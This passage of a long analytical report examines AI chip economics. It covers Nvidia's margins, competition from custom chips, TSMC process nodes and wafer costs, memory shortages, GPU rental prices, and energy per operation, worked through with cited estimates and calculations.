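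But these margins cover the whole company, and data-center products grew from 56% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2023 to 88% in fiscal 2025. If Nvidia had earned a constant 78% margin on those products and 45% on everything else, mainly gaming cards, this shift alone would have raised its overall margin from 63% to 74%. The 78% and 45% figures are only illustrative, but the example shows that company-wide margins don't establish that AI chips became more profitable.

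The limited evidence on individual chips suggests that margins fell between Hopper and Blackwell. SemiAnalysis put the H100's gross margin above 85%, so at a price of $30,000 the chip cost less than $4,500 to make. At $37,000, the B200's margin would be about 83%. TPP per dollar of price doubled from the H100 to the B200, while TPP per dollar of production cost rose by a factor of at most 1.8. Part of buyers' gain therefore seems to have come from a smaller markup, but this is uncertain because the ranges for the B200's price and cost allow a margin from 78% to 86%. Epoch AI adds that Nvidia probably earns less than its chip-level margins suggest, since it sells most Blackwell chips as part of larger systems.

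### Scarcity, or simply the price

People who expect competition to lower Nvidia's margins can treat today's prices as a temporary effect of scarcity. If Nvidia sold the GB200 at Broadcom's estimated 60% margin, the price would fall from $37,000 to $16,000. Performance per dollar would rise 2.3-fold without any improvement in the chip, which equals nearly three years of progress at 33% a year. On this view, progress should be measured by production cost, and buyers will eventually receive the gains that high margins now keep from them.

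The opposing argument is that buyers have paid these prices for years, and a discount that may never come doesn't help them train models. A chip company also has to recover its spending on research and software, which production cost omits. But that spending explains only a small part of Nvidia's margin. In the quarter to October 2025, its gross margin was 73% of revenue. Research, sales and administration took up about 10 percentage points of that, and the other 63 were operating profit.

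Production cost is the better measure of whether research improved the chips, and price is the better measure of how much computing the boom's money bought. Forecasting future prices requires both, plus a guess about competition.

### Competition so far

Google now offers its chips more widely. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic committed to using up to one million TPUs, and in February 2026 Meta entered talks about a multibillion-dollar deployment, according to Tom's Hardware. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that sales of TPU systems helped Google Cloud's revenue double to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

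Google has plenty of room to undercut Nvidia. If it charged nearly $26,000 for an Ironwood chip, it would match the GB300's TPP per dollar and earn a gross margin of more than 50%, on top of Broadcom's.

The competing business is still small next to Nvidia's, though. At the $12,000 Google pays, a million Ironwood chips would cost $12 billion, about a ninth of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Amazon says in Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* that sales of its own chips passed an annual rate of $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a figure that includes general-purpose processors and networking chips as well as Trainium. Amazon also keeps buying from Nvidia. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* reports that AWS plans to deploy another two million Nvidia GPUs over two years.

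There is no sign yet that custom chips have pushed Nvidia's prices down. Nvidia has raised prices to recover the higher cost of memory, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Says Memory Pricing Beyond 'Expectations'* (2026). In August 2026, the company forecast that its gross margin would fall from 75% to a low of 71–72% before the increases took effect. At unchanged prices, that drop would imply a rise of about 14% in production costs. Buyers don't benefit from this lower margin, because the money goes to memory suppliers.

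Nvidia might have raised prices further without competition, and large customers may win private discounts by threatening to switch. But rivals can't expand quickly even if they charge less. TPUs need the same kinds of memory and TSMC packaging as Nvidia's GPUs, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia takes 63–70% of TSMC's capacity for that packaging.

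## TSMC's manufacturing processes

TSMC makes the silicon for both Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, so better manufacturing could improve both at once. But the boom has not made new manufacturing processes arrive sooner. TSMC's N2 process entered volume production in late 2025, on the schedule the company had set before ChatGPT's release. It fits only 10–20% more transistors into a given area than its predecessor. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which dominated sales from 2023 to 2025, both use a family of processes that dates from 2020.

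### How a new process makes computing cheaper

Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node. A new node fits more transistors onto a wafer, the silicon disc from which a factory cuts its chips. Smaller transistors also need less energy to switch, so a chip can run faster on the same power or use less power at the same speed. Against these gains stands a higher price for each wafer:

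cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ good transistors per wafer

The number of good transistors is the number of dies on the wafer, times the share that work, times the transistors on each die.

According to *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2019), the cost per transistor fell by 20–30% a year for decades. Each new node shrank the smallest features by 30% in each direction, which halved the area of a transistor. Processing a wafer became more expensive at each node, but manufacturers occasionally moved to larger wafers, which brought the cost per area back down. The cost per transistor therefore fell by about half with each node, which is a decline of 21% a year with a node every three years, as was usual until the mid-1990s, and almost 30% a year with a node every two years.

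Both conditions had stopped holding well before the boom. The industry last moved to larger wafers around 2002, and Flamm dates the end of the two-year cycle of new nodes to 2014. Intel then took nearly five years to reach its next node.

### Cost per transistor at N5, N3 and N2

Calculating the cost requires a density figure, and TSMC's claims are a poor guide. TSMC (2019) claimed that N5 packs logic circuits about 1.84 times as densely as N7. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* measured N5 circuits in electron-microscope images of an Apple chip and found 137.6 million transistors per square millimeter, only 1.52 times the figure for N7. TSMC had compared layouts of a whole processor core, which a designer can make smaller by accepting a lower speed.

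Angstronomics puts N3E, the main version of N3, at 215 million transistors per square millimeter. For N2, TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) gives 236 million, while Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* reports a TechInsights estimate of 313 million. The higher figure would make N2 almost 1.5 times as dense as N3E, but TSMC claims no more than about 1.2 times. TechInsights therefore probably calculates density differently, and 236 million fits the other two figures better.

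A standard wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of about 70,700 mm². A wafer filled completely with the densest circuits would hold 9.7 trillion transistors at N5, 15.2 trillion at N3E and 16.7 trillion at N2.

TSMC doesn't publish wafer prices, and the estimates disagree. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Expected to Charge $25,000 per 2nm Wafer* gives figures from The Information Network, a research firm. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* (2025) lists rumored prices, including $18,000 to $20,000 for N3, but supply-chain sources cited by TrendForce put N3 at $25,000 to $27,000. *TSMC to raise advanced-process prices by up to 10 percent* (van Gerven, 2025) puts an N5 wafer at about $18,000. The table uses the middle of each range and shows the wafer price followed by the cost per billion transistors.

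| Price estimates | N5 | N3 | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information Network | $13,495 (2020); $1.39 | $19,865; $1.31 | $25,000; $1.50 |
| Rumored prices in Tom's Hardware | $16,000; $1.65 | $19,000; $1.25 | $30,000; $1.80 |
| Van Gerven (N5) and TrendForce (N3, N2) | $18,000; $1.85 | $26,000; $1.71 | $30,000; $1.80 |

In every row, the price per transistor fell from N5 to N3 and rose from N3 to N2. Adjusting for inflation makes N2 compare more favorably with N5. The Information Network's 2020 price for an N5 wafer is worth about $17,100 in late-2025 dollars, or $1.76 per billion transistors. At $25,000 per wafer, N2 is 15% cheaper per transistor than N5 was at its launch, a decline of about 3% a year. At $30,000, it is slightly more expensive.

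Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, doubts the $30,000 figure for N2 and expects a lower price. His firm, TechInsights, had forecast a price under $20,000 for N3 when customers insisted it was $20,000 to $25,000. The firm later analyzed TSMC's accounts and estimated that the volume price was thousands of dollars below $20,000. But if he is right about N3, the cost per transistor may still have risen at N2, because the N3 price used for comparison would also be lower.

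The cost per transistor is much higher for actual AI chips than in these figures, because large dies waste the edge of the wafer, many have defects, and designers don't use the densest circuits everywhere. On Epoch AI's figures for the B200, a $17,000 wafer yields 39 good dies with about 4.1 trillion transistors in total, or $4.20 per billion. A separate model in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) gives a similar $5.40 per billion for a large AI die at N5, roughly doubling to $11 at A16, the successor to N2. Bajarin is more confident that the cost rises than in the exact amounts. The model is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how much of the increase comes from assumptions about defects.

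Nvidia's customers would hardly notice such an increase. If the B200's wafers cost $30,000 instead of $17,000, its two dies would cost about $670 more, which is less than 2% of the GPU's $37,000 price. A new node is valuable to Nvidia mainly because it allows more computing within the limits on die size and power.

### The schedule and the gains

The table shows how TSMC says each full node compares with the previous one. N3 is the last of these nodes to enter production before or around ChatGPT's release.

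| Node | Volume production | Years since previous node | Density | Speed at same power | Power at same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | second quarter of 2020 | 2 | 1.84 times | +15% | −30% |
| N3 | second half of 2022 | about 2.5 | up to 1.7 times | up to +15% | up to −30% |
| N2 (against N3E) | fourth quarter of 2025 | about 3 | over 1.15 times | +15% | −30% |
| A14 | 2028, planned | about 2.5 | about 1.2 times | +10–15% | −25–30% |

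The intervals are no shorter than before the boom. Focus Taiwan (2025) reports that N2 met TSMC's original roadmap, and in mid-2022 Angstronomics already expected the first N2 devices from 2026.

A16 may be an exception. It adds wiring that delivers power from the back of the wafer, and TSMC says it will run 8–10% faster than an improved version of N2 at the same power. Jones expected it in 2027 but mentioned reports that TSMC had moved it up to 2026. TrendForce (2025) reports that, as of October 2025, TSMC planned volume production for the second half of 2026. A one-year gain on an intermediate node would be a modest acceleration, and the evidence for it is a change in an outside forecast.

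Transistor density has grown more slowly since N5. It rose by 23% a year from N7 to N5 on Angstronomics' measure, but by only about 10% a year from N5 to N2, based on TrendForce's figure for N2.

The causes are largely physical. Angstronomics explains that the wires connecting transistors are harder to shrink than the transistors themselves, because thin wires have too much resistance. Memory and analog circuits also shrink less than logic. According to James of the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest, logic density rose by a factor of 1.8 from N7 to N5, while memory needed 75% of its former area and analog circuits about 85%. A chip with half its area in logic, 30% in memory and 20% in analog would therefore have shrunk to 67% of its former size, raising overall density by a factor of only about 1.5.

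TechInsights' *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* attributes N3's higher cost partly to layers that lithography machines have to expose more than once. For N3E, TSMC gave up some density to return to single exposures on some of those layers.

Power savings have held up better, at around 30% per node, and may be larger than TSMC announced. A 30% cut in power is equivalent to a 43% gain in power efficiency, but Jones found that a chart TSMC showed at a conference in December 2024 implied a 55% gain from N3 to N2. TSMC left the chart out of the published paper. Because the time between nodes has grown, a constant gain per node means slower progress per year.

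### Blackwell without a new node

Hopper's 4N process and Blackwell's 4NP are custom versions of TSMC's technology. WikiChip lists 4N among the 5-nanometer processes, and TSMC describes its standard N4 as an enhanced N5 with compatible design rules. The B200 therefore shipped more than four years after TSMC's 5-nanometer family entered volume production.

The switch to Blackwell produced nearly all the growth in average price-performance in 2024 and 2025, but Blackwell did not use a new generation of manufacturing, so a new process did not cause that growth.

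Refinements within the N5 family may have helped. TSMC says N4P, a standard version that entered volume production in 2023, performs 11% better than N5. Nvidia also packed transistors more tightly, from about 98 million per square millimeter in the H100 to about 130 million in the B200. The H100's density is close to what Angstronomics calculates for N5's larger, faster circuits, so Nvidia could increase density without a new node.

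Rubin's process, N3P, is a refined version of N3, and the chip's estimated 1.6-fold gain in transistor density almost exactly matches the gain from N5 to N3E. Rubin is the first Nvidia data-center GPU since Hopper to benefit from a new node, but the boom did not lead to the node's development. TSMC wrote in its annual report for 2020 that N3 development was on track for production in the second half of 2022.

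Nvidia's GPUs have also fallen further behind TSMC's newest technology. The A100 came out about two years after N7 entered production, and Rubin began shipping almost four years after N3 did. Money from the boom could pay for an earlier move to N2. Closing the gap would give Nvidia a one-time gain, even if TSMC's own progress didn't speed up.

### What the capital buys

Most of TSMC's investment goes to expanding production. It budgeted $60–64 billion for capital spending in 2026, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). About 70–80% of that goes to advanced processes. The company is adding three N3 factories, converting N5 equipment to N3, and building 13 advanced production and packaging plants in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC plans to raise N2 and A16 capacity from under 20,000 wafers a month in late 2025 to 200,000 by 2028.

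Adding capacity has become more expensive. Bajarin estimates that equipment and buildings for 50,000 wafers a month cost $16 billion at N5 and $28–30 billion at N2 and A16. One reason is that TSMC can use less of its old equipment for the new processes. If TSMC spread these costs over five years of full production, they would come to about $5,300 per wafer at N5 and $9,700 at N2. The $4,400 difference is roughly a third of the gap between the estimated wafer prices.

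Another 10–20% of the budget, or $6–13 billion, goes to advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other items. A GPU die can't be used until it is packaged, so a shortage of packaging capacity can limit the supply of AI chips even when wafers are plentiful.

Packaging also limits how large a chip can be. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, chief executive C.C. Wei said the company was mass-producing packages five times as large as the reticle limit, the maximum size of a single die (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*, transcript in Chinese). TSMC is developing packages 9 and 14 times the limit. These will allow faster GPUs, but a buyer still pays for every die, as with Blackwell's second die. Performance per dollar rises only if joining the dies in one package costs less than connecting separate chips.

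More capacity can lower prices by ending a shortage, and defect rates usually fall as factories gain experience from higher volume, but neither gives chip designers a better manufacturing process. TSMC depends on research for that, and TechSpot reports that the company's research spending rose only 8.8% in 2024.

### How long manufacturing research takes

Wei told investors in July 2026 that a process such as A14 now takes five to seven years to develop, build capacity for and bring to full production. A14 is due in 2028, so work on it would have begun between 2021 and 2023, and even that process may predate the boom. If TSMC had started developing a process in early 2023 in response to ChatGPT, it would reach customers between 2028 and 2030.

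The underlying inventions take far longer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuits using light with less than a tenth of the wavelength used in older machines. Researchers produced the first images with EUV light in the mid-1980s, and the equipment maker ASML delivered prototype machines in 2006. In 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to help fund ASML's research to speed it up. Although prototypes already existed, TSMC's first EUV process, N7+, did not reach volume production until 2019, seven years after the agreement.

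The transistors in N2 have a similarly long history. In earlier nodes, the gate that switches a transistor on and off covers three sides of the channel through which current flows. In N2, the gate surrounds the channel completely, which reduces leakage, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. Engineers at Toshiba described a transistor with a surrounding gate in 1988, 37 years before TSMC put one into volume production. Samsung put the design into production before TSMC did, at its 3-nanometer node.

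These are unusually hard cases, and much of the delay came from waiting until simpler methods stopped working. But the boom does not seem to have shortened the wait for the next big tool either, High-NA EUV, which prints finer details. In 2022, Angstronomics thought TSMC might introduce it during the life of N2. TSMC now plans to adopt it in 2030, when Wei expects it to be mature and cheap enough for volume production.

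A14 offers the best hint of faster development. In July 2026, TSMC's test memory for the new process had a yield (the share that works) close to 90%. N2's test memory had an average yield above 80% in December 2024, about a year before volume production. A14 is at least that far from volume production. However, A14 uses the second generation of the transistors introduced with N2, so its engineers could build on earlier work. TSMC has also kept the 2028 production date it gave when it presented the process.

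### Did AI money prevent a slowdown?

Even if TSMC released new nodes on the same schedule as before, the AI boom could have had a large effect, since those nodes might otherwise have come later or not at all. Bajarin argues that without AI companies, progress at the leading edge would have slowed drastically or paused. He reasons that once a new node no longer makes transistors cheaper, customers need another reason to pay for it, and most products don't offer one. AI companies can pay because they care about how much computing they get from each watt and each data center, and silicon is a small part of their costs.

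TSMC's accounts are consistent with this. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, supplied 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones supplied 21%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Reported price increases for 2026 were also larger for AI chips (up to 10%) than for smartphone chips (about 5%).

New nodes at first need financial support from older ones. TSMC expected the start of N2 production to lower its gross margin by 3–4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. If N2 brought in about a tenth of revenue in those months, its gross margin was 30–40 points below the rest of the business. Sales of chips made on older processes, many of them AI chips, made up for N2's lower margin.

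But the argument does not fit N2 well. TSMC had developed much of the process and set its schedule before ChatGPT's release, so it could not have been counting on revenue from the boom. Wei expected smartphones as well as AI to drive N2's growth in 2026. At most, AI spending let TSMC build more N2 capacity and charge more for it. Earlier nodes had also lowered TSMC's margins, and the company kept introducing new ones.

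The case is stronger for A16. Jones has heard that customers in high-performance computing want power delivery from the back of the wafer, while phone chip makers don't want it because of its cost. If phone chip makers don't use A16, TSMC will have built it for a market that the boom greatly enlarged.

It would support Bajarin's view if phone makers skipped A14 or adopted it years late while AI companies filled the factories, and count against it if phone makers bought the first wafers at full price, as they did for earlier nodes. Internal TSMC plans from before the boom would be better evidence than these orders, particularly if they showed later dates for A16 and A14 than the current ones. A slump in AI spending would be the hardest test, because TSMC would then have to decide whether to postpone its next node.

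Even a modest effect on the timing of new nodes could matter. If a new node cuts power by 30% every three years, the work done per unit of energy rises by 12.6% a year. If the interval grew to four years, the rate would fall to 9.3%, so preventing that delay would add about three percentage points a year. This could not have affected the growth in GPU price-performance up to 2025, because the GPUs behind that growth used a process family that was already in production in 2020.

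## Memory chips and rented GPUs during the shortage

A shortage can multiply the price of an existing product within months, while a new TSMC process changes the cost of a transistor by a few percent a year. One common memory chip cost 5.5 times as much in September 2026 as in October 2025. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost 38% more per hour in March 2026 than in October 2025. Neither product had changed, so the boom reduced how much memory or computing a dollar bought.

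### Memory prices since 2023

Processors keep the data they are working on in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). Most servers and personal computers use a standard type called DDR5 or its predecessor, DDR4. HBM, the memory in AI chips, consists of DRAM chips stacked and placed beside the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron earn about 90% of the world's DRAM revenue. Large customers buy under contract, while smaller lots trade at spot prices that change daily.

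DRAM prices fell in the boom's first year and then rose. According to Libnanews' *AMR Price* (2026), Micron's average DRAM price dropped by nearly half in fiscal 2023, which ended nine months after ChatGPT's release. It then rose by just over 10% in fiscal 2024, just over 40% in 2025, and about 180% in 2026. The fiscal 2026 average was roughly 2.3 times the 2022 level and more than four times the 2023 low. Part of the rise came from Micron selling more of its expensive products, such as HBM.

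The steepest price increases began in late 2025. TrendForce found that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45–50% in the last quarter of that year, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). TrendForce had forecast a rise of 8–13%, and in late October it raised the forecast to only 18–23%, according to its *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). DRAM contract prices rose nearly 400% from September 2025 to May 2026, according to Bloomberg data in Knight's *NAND contract prices surge over 600% since September 2025, DRAM up ~400%*.

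Prices have since risen more slowly. In November 2026, the contract price of a widely used DDR4 chip rose 1.8% to $28, according to HeadTopics' *AI 수요에도 D램 상승세 둔화, 낸드 23개월 만에 하락 전환* (2026). GSMinfo's *Ціни на пам’ять DDR4 нарешті почали знижуватися після рекордного подорожчання* (2026) reports that DDR4 chips of the same size fell about 7% on the spot market that month, to $43. Buyers without a contract were still paying over 50% more than those with one.

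The table shows several of these prices on one scale. The DDR5 prices and the 2018 peak come from TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* (2026). The HBM3E price comes from The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026), and the HBM4 forecast comes from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

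| Memory | Date | Price per gigabit |
|---|---|---|
| Server DRAM, previous peak | 2018 | about $1.00 |
| DDR5, contract | October 2025 | $0.54 |
| DDR5, contract | September 2026 | $3.00 |
| DDR4, contract | November 2026 | $3.50 |
| HBM3E (Samsung) | 2026 | about $1.50 |
| HBM4 | 2027, forecast | $3.00–5.50 |

HBM prices reacted later because makers sell HBM under longer contracts. Nvidia began negotiating its 2026 supply in May 2025, and the first prices discussed were well below those for 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E cost more than four times as much as DDR5, TrendForce estimates in Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). By September 2026, DDR5, the ordinary memory that PC makers buy, cost about twice as much per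 gigabit as HBM3E, the premium memory that AI chip makers buy.

That advantage is unlikely to last. TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise 121% in 2027, partly because buyers are moving to the more expensive HBM4. Korean media report that Samsung has asked for $4 to $5 a gigabit for HBM4, though final contract prices may be lower.

### How HBM takes capacity from ordinary memory

HBM and ordinary DRAM need the same advanced production lines. A wafer yields fewer gigabits of HBM than of ordinary DRAM, because each HBM die needs room for vertical connections and one faulty die can ruin a whole stack. So when a maker moves wafers to HBM, the supply of ordinary DRAM shrinks by more than the supply of HBM grows.

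heise online's *Chip market grew by over 20 percent in 2025* (2026) reports that HBM brought in about 23% of the three big makers' DRAM revenue in 2025. At four times the price of other DRAM, this would be only about 7% of the gigabits. HBM's share of wafers was higher than 7%, because each wafer yields fewer gigabits, but probably below 23%, because HBM earned more per wafer than ordinary memory until early 2026.

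Demand for server memory contributed to the shortage alongside HBM. TrendForce attributes the jump in late 2025 to cloud companies, which began ordering large amounts of memory for general-purpose servers as well as AI servers. According to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026), makers then moved their advanced processes and new capacity to server memory and HBM, leaving less for other products. TechRadar reports that phone and PC shipments had fallen about 20% by the third quarter of 2026.

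The shortage of ordinary memory then pushed up HBM prices. The Tribune reports that in the first quarter of 2026, makers began to earn more from a wafer of DDR5 server memory than from a wafer of HBM. They no longer had a financial reason to favor HBM, so its buyers had to offer more to keep their share of the wafers.

Some of the largest buyers are partly protected from price increases. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) reports that several US cloud companies signed multi-year contracts that limit how far suppliers can raise prices. Such limits cover nearly half of memory purchases, according to MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* (2026).

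### Memory's share of an AI chip's cost

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The 2025 share could be anywhere from 54% to 73% if all the cost estimates are wrong in the directions that shift it most. Processor dies accounted for about 13%.

Most of this increase probably came from putting more memory in each chip, because HBM prices had not yet surged. The B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 in the H100. Epoch AI estimates that HBM3E costs $15 a gigabyte, or just under $1.90 a gigabit. At that price, the B300's memory costs about $4,300, roughly half of the chip's $8,200 production cost.

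At TrendForce's forecast price for HBM4, 288 gigabytes would cost between $6,900 and $12,700. If the other parts cost the same, memory would make up 64–77% of the total. What this does to performance per dollar depends on the seller's profit margin:

- If Nvidia added only the extra cost to the B300's $42,000 price, performance per dollar would fall by 6–17%.
- If it raised the price enough to keep its percentage margin, performance per dollar would fall by 24–50%.

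Chip designers can also save money by using less memory. 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026) reports that several are considering stacks of 8 memory dies for 2027 instead of the 12 they had planned. Shorter stacks cost 10–20% more per gigabit, because each still needs its own base die, but they let makers supply more chips from the same wafers. A chip with shorter stacks could have the same peak speed per dollar but be less useful for large models.

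### Why slow memory limits fast chips

Memory capacity per dollar has improved almost as slowly as bandwidth per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that capacity per dollar rose by 9.0% a year across Nvidia's data-center GPUs, compared with 7.8% for bandwidth per dollar. For GPUs with cheaper graphics memory, the rates were 11.4% and 4.6%. For the best chip of each year, both measures rose by less than 6% annually. These rates use the price of the whole GPU, so they also reflect Nvidia's margins and spending on other parts of the chip.

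Over ten years, bandwidth's 7.8% a year is a gain of 2.1 times, while the 40.8% growth in FP16 speed per dollar is a gain of about 31 times. How much of that speed a program can use depends on how many operations it does for each byte it reads:

usable speed = the lower of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second and perform about 1,000 trillion FP16 operations a second, so it must do roughly 300 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. A language model writing text for one user reads nearly all of its stored numbers, called weights, for each token. At 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition, or about one operation per byte. The H100 would then run at about 0.3% of its peak speed, and doubling the number of arithmetic units would not make it write text any faster.

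Cloud companies get around this by serving many users at once, so the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. But the chip also has to store and read separate data for each user's conversation, so its memory capacity limits how many users can share it, and its memory bandwidth limits how fast it can serve them.

Slower gains in memory bandwidth per dollar hold back overall progress. Suppose a program spends half its time on arithmetic and half on reading memory, with no overlap. If arithmetic per dollar improves by 40.8% a year and bandwidth per dollar by 7.8%, the program gets 22% more work per dollar in the first year. Reading memory then takes up a growing share of the remaining time, so the average gain over ten years is only 15% a year. Better software can reduce the amount of data a program reads, so the real slowdown may be smaller.

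### The price of an hour on an H100

Rental prices respond to a shortage faster than purchase prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) introduces an index of H100 rental prices under one-year contracts. Each month, the firm surveys more than 100 cloud companies and other buyers and sellers, and uses the middle half of the prices they report. It checks the results against actual transactions, including some it arranges itself.

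Most GPU rental is under contracts of at least six months, and the prices are usually private. Advertised prices are easier to collect, but cloud companies often leave them unchanged for months, even when their GPUs are sold out. An index of contract prices is therefore a better measure of what most customers pay, though outsiders can't easily check one that relies on a private survey.

LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026) gives an earlier peak of around $8 an hour for renting an H100, probably from the shortage of 2023 and 2024. By October 2025, the price had fallen to $1.70 on SemiAnalysis' index. Typical customers likely saw a smaller drop, because the $8 figure may be a short-term rate. SemiAnalysis also found customers in 2026 renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

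The contract price then rose to $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October, an index of transactions at specialist GPU cloud companies was $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

Other data also show an increase in 2026, but its size and timing differ between sources. Using figures from Ornn, a company that tracks GPU rental prices, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a 35% rise since January, and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports 54%. The latter also reports that the H100's price first fell about 23% below its January level, in the same months that SemiAnalysis' contract price was rising.

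In late May, Ornn's index and a rival from Silicon Data were almost equal, at $2.63 and $2.64. But Silicon Data's index had climbed steadily, while Ornn's had jumped to about $3.20 and then fallen, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*. Independent benchmarks are still new. S&P Global Energy began publishing daily rental prices for the H100 and three newer Nvidia GPUs only around the start of December 2026.

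SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand from AI agents, image and video generators, and freely available models. AI developers also renewed their contracts, so few older GPUs came back onto the market. Expensive memory added to the shortage. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs rose, so some cloud companies delayed or canceled new data centers. This explanation is plausible, but price data alone can't show how much each cause contributed.

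### Separating scarcity from technology

A rental price can be converted into computing per dollar:

operations per dollar = peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600 ÷ hourly price

Assuming a program achieves 40% of the chip's peak speed, a rented H100 delivered 8.5 × 10¹⁷ dense FP16 operations per dollar in October 2025, when an hour cost $1.70, and 6.1 × 10¹⁷ in March 2026, when it cost $2.35. The 28% fall would be the same for any other share of peak speed that stayed constant. At the pre-boom rate of improvement, 33% a year, recovering from it would take more than a year.

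All of this fall came from the price, because the chip's peak speed stayed the same. Scarcity can also offset better technology, as a comparison of two chip generations shows. Tunguz (2026), using Ornn's data, reports that the B200's rent rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April. He also gives the difference between the B200's and H200's rents, which implies the H200 prices below.

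| | Early March 2026 | Late April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H200, price per hour | $2.03 | $3.15 |
| B200, price per hour | $2.31 | $4.95 |
| H200, operations per dollar | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| B200, operations per dollar | 14.0 × 10¹⁷ | 6.5 × 10¹⁷ |

In early March, switching from an H200 to a B200 doubled the computing a customer got per dollar. Six weeks later, a B200 provided less computing per dollar than an H200 had in March. Measuring from March exaggerates the change because rents had dipped in the first quarter. But the B200's rent was later 111% above its January level, which cut its operations per dollar by more than half.

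The gap between the two chips on a given day also depends on more than technology. The B200's advantage shrank from 2 times to 1.4 times in those six weeks because its rent rose faster.

### Why new supply comes late

Memory makers can do little to increase output once their factories are full, because building and equipping a new factory usually takes two years or more. TechRadar reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while the amount of memory shipped rose only about 4%. If both figures cover the same period, the average price per gigabit rose about 4.5-fold, which accounts for almost all of the increase in revenue.

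A surge in demand can therefore lower computing per dollar at first and raise it later. Buyers compete for a fixed supply and push up prices. The resulting profits help pay for new factories, and prices fall when those factories start producing. GPUs face a similar delay because they need HBM and advanced packaging as well as processor dies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that all three have been in short supply since 2023.

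The first years of H100 rentals fit this pattern. Prices were high during the early shortage and fell to their lowest point in October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. But Blackwell chips were also replacing H100s by then, so some of the fall came from competition with better technology. The second rise, from late 2025, must come from scarcity, since newer and faster chips should make old ones cheaper.

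Memory prices don't fit the pattern in the first years of the boom. They halved in 2023, even as demand for AI chips rose sharply, because memory makers had more capacity than customers wanted. Micron responded by cutting production and investment. Supply is fixed only when factories are running near their limits, and memory makers reached that point about three years after ChatGPT's release. The 2023 cuts probably made the later shortage worse.

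Since late 2025, memory has followed the first half of the pattern, but prices have not yet fallen. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in July that all three large makers were starting up new factories, but it forecast a worse shortage in 2027. In November it forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise every quarter through the middle of 2027, then stay flat or rise by up to 5% a quarter. Together, these quarterly forecasts imply prices 8–31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Suppliers expect memory to stay scarce into 2028 or beyond.

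Prices could also fall because buyers run out of money. HeadTopics reports that TrendForce now expects weaker memory demand in 2027 and 2028, as cloud companies run short of cash and other parts. If prices drop while shipments rise sharply, that would support the view that the boom eventually makes memory cheaper by paying for new factories. If prices drop while shipments stay flat, that would show only that demand had weakened.

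## Energy per operation

Energy per operation is a cleaner test of the technology than price, because a shortage can double the rent on a GPU without changing how much electricity the chip uses for each calculation. For 16-bit arithmetic, progress did not accelerate. The energy that Nvidia's flagship GPUs need per operation fell very quickly from 2016 to 2020, more slowly until 2024, and not at all between the B200 and Rubin. For 8-bit arithmetic, however, Rubin improved on the B200 unusually fast.

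### Watts and joules

A watt is one joule per second, so a chip's speed divided by its power gives the number of operations it performs per joule. The inverse is the energy cost of a fixed amount of work:

joules per trillion operations = rated power (watts) ÷ peak speed (TFLOPS)

The H100 has a rated power of 700 watts and a dense FP16 speed of 1,000 TFLOPS, so a trillion operations take 0.70 joules.

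Neither number depends on Nvidia's profit margin, customers' discounts or inflation. Prices can still affect them indirectly. Raising a chip's voltage and clock speed makes it faster but increases the energy per operation, and buyers have more reason to accept this tradeoff when chips are expensive and electricity is cheap.

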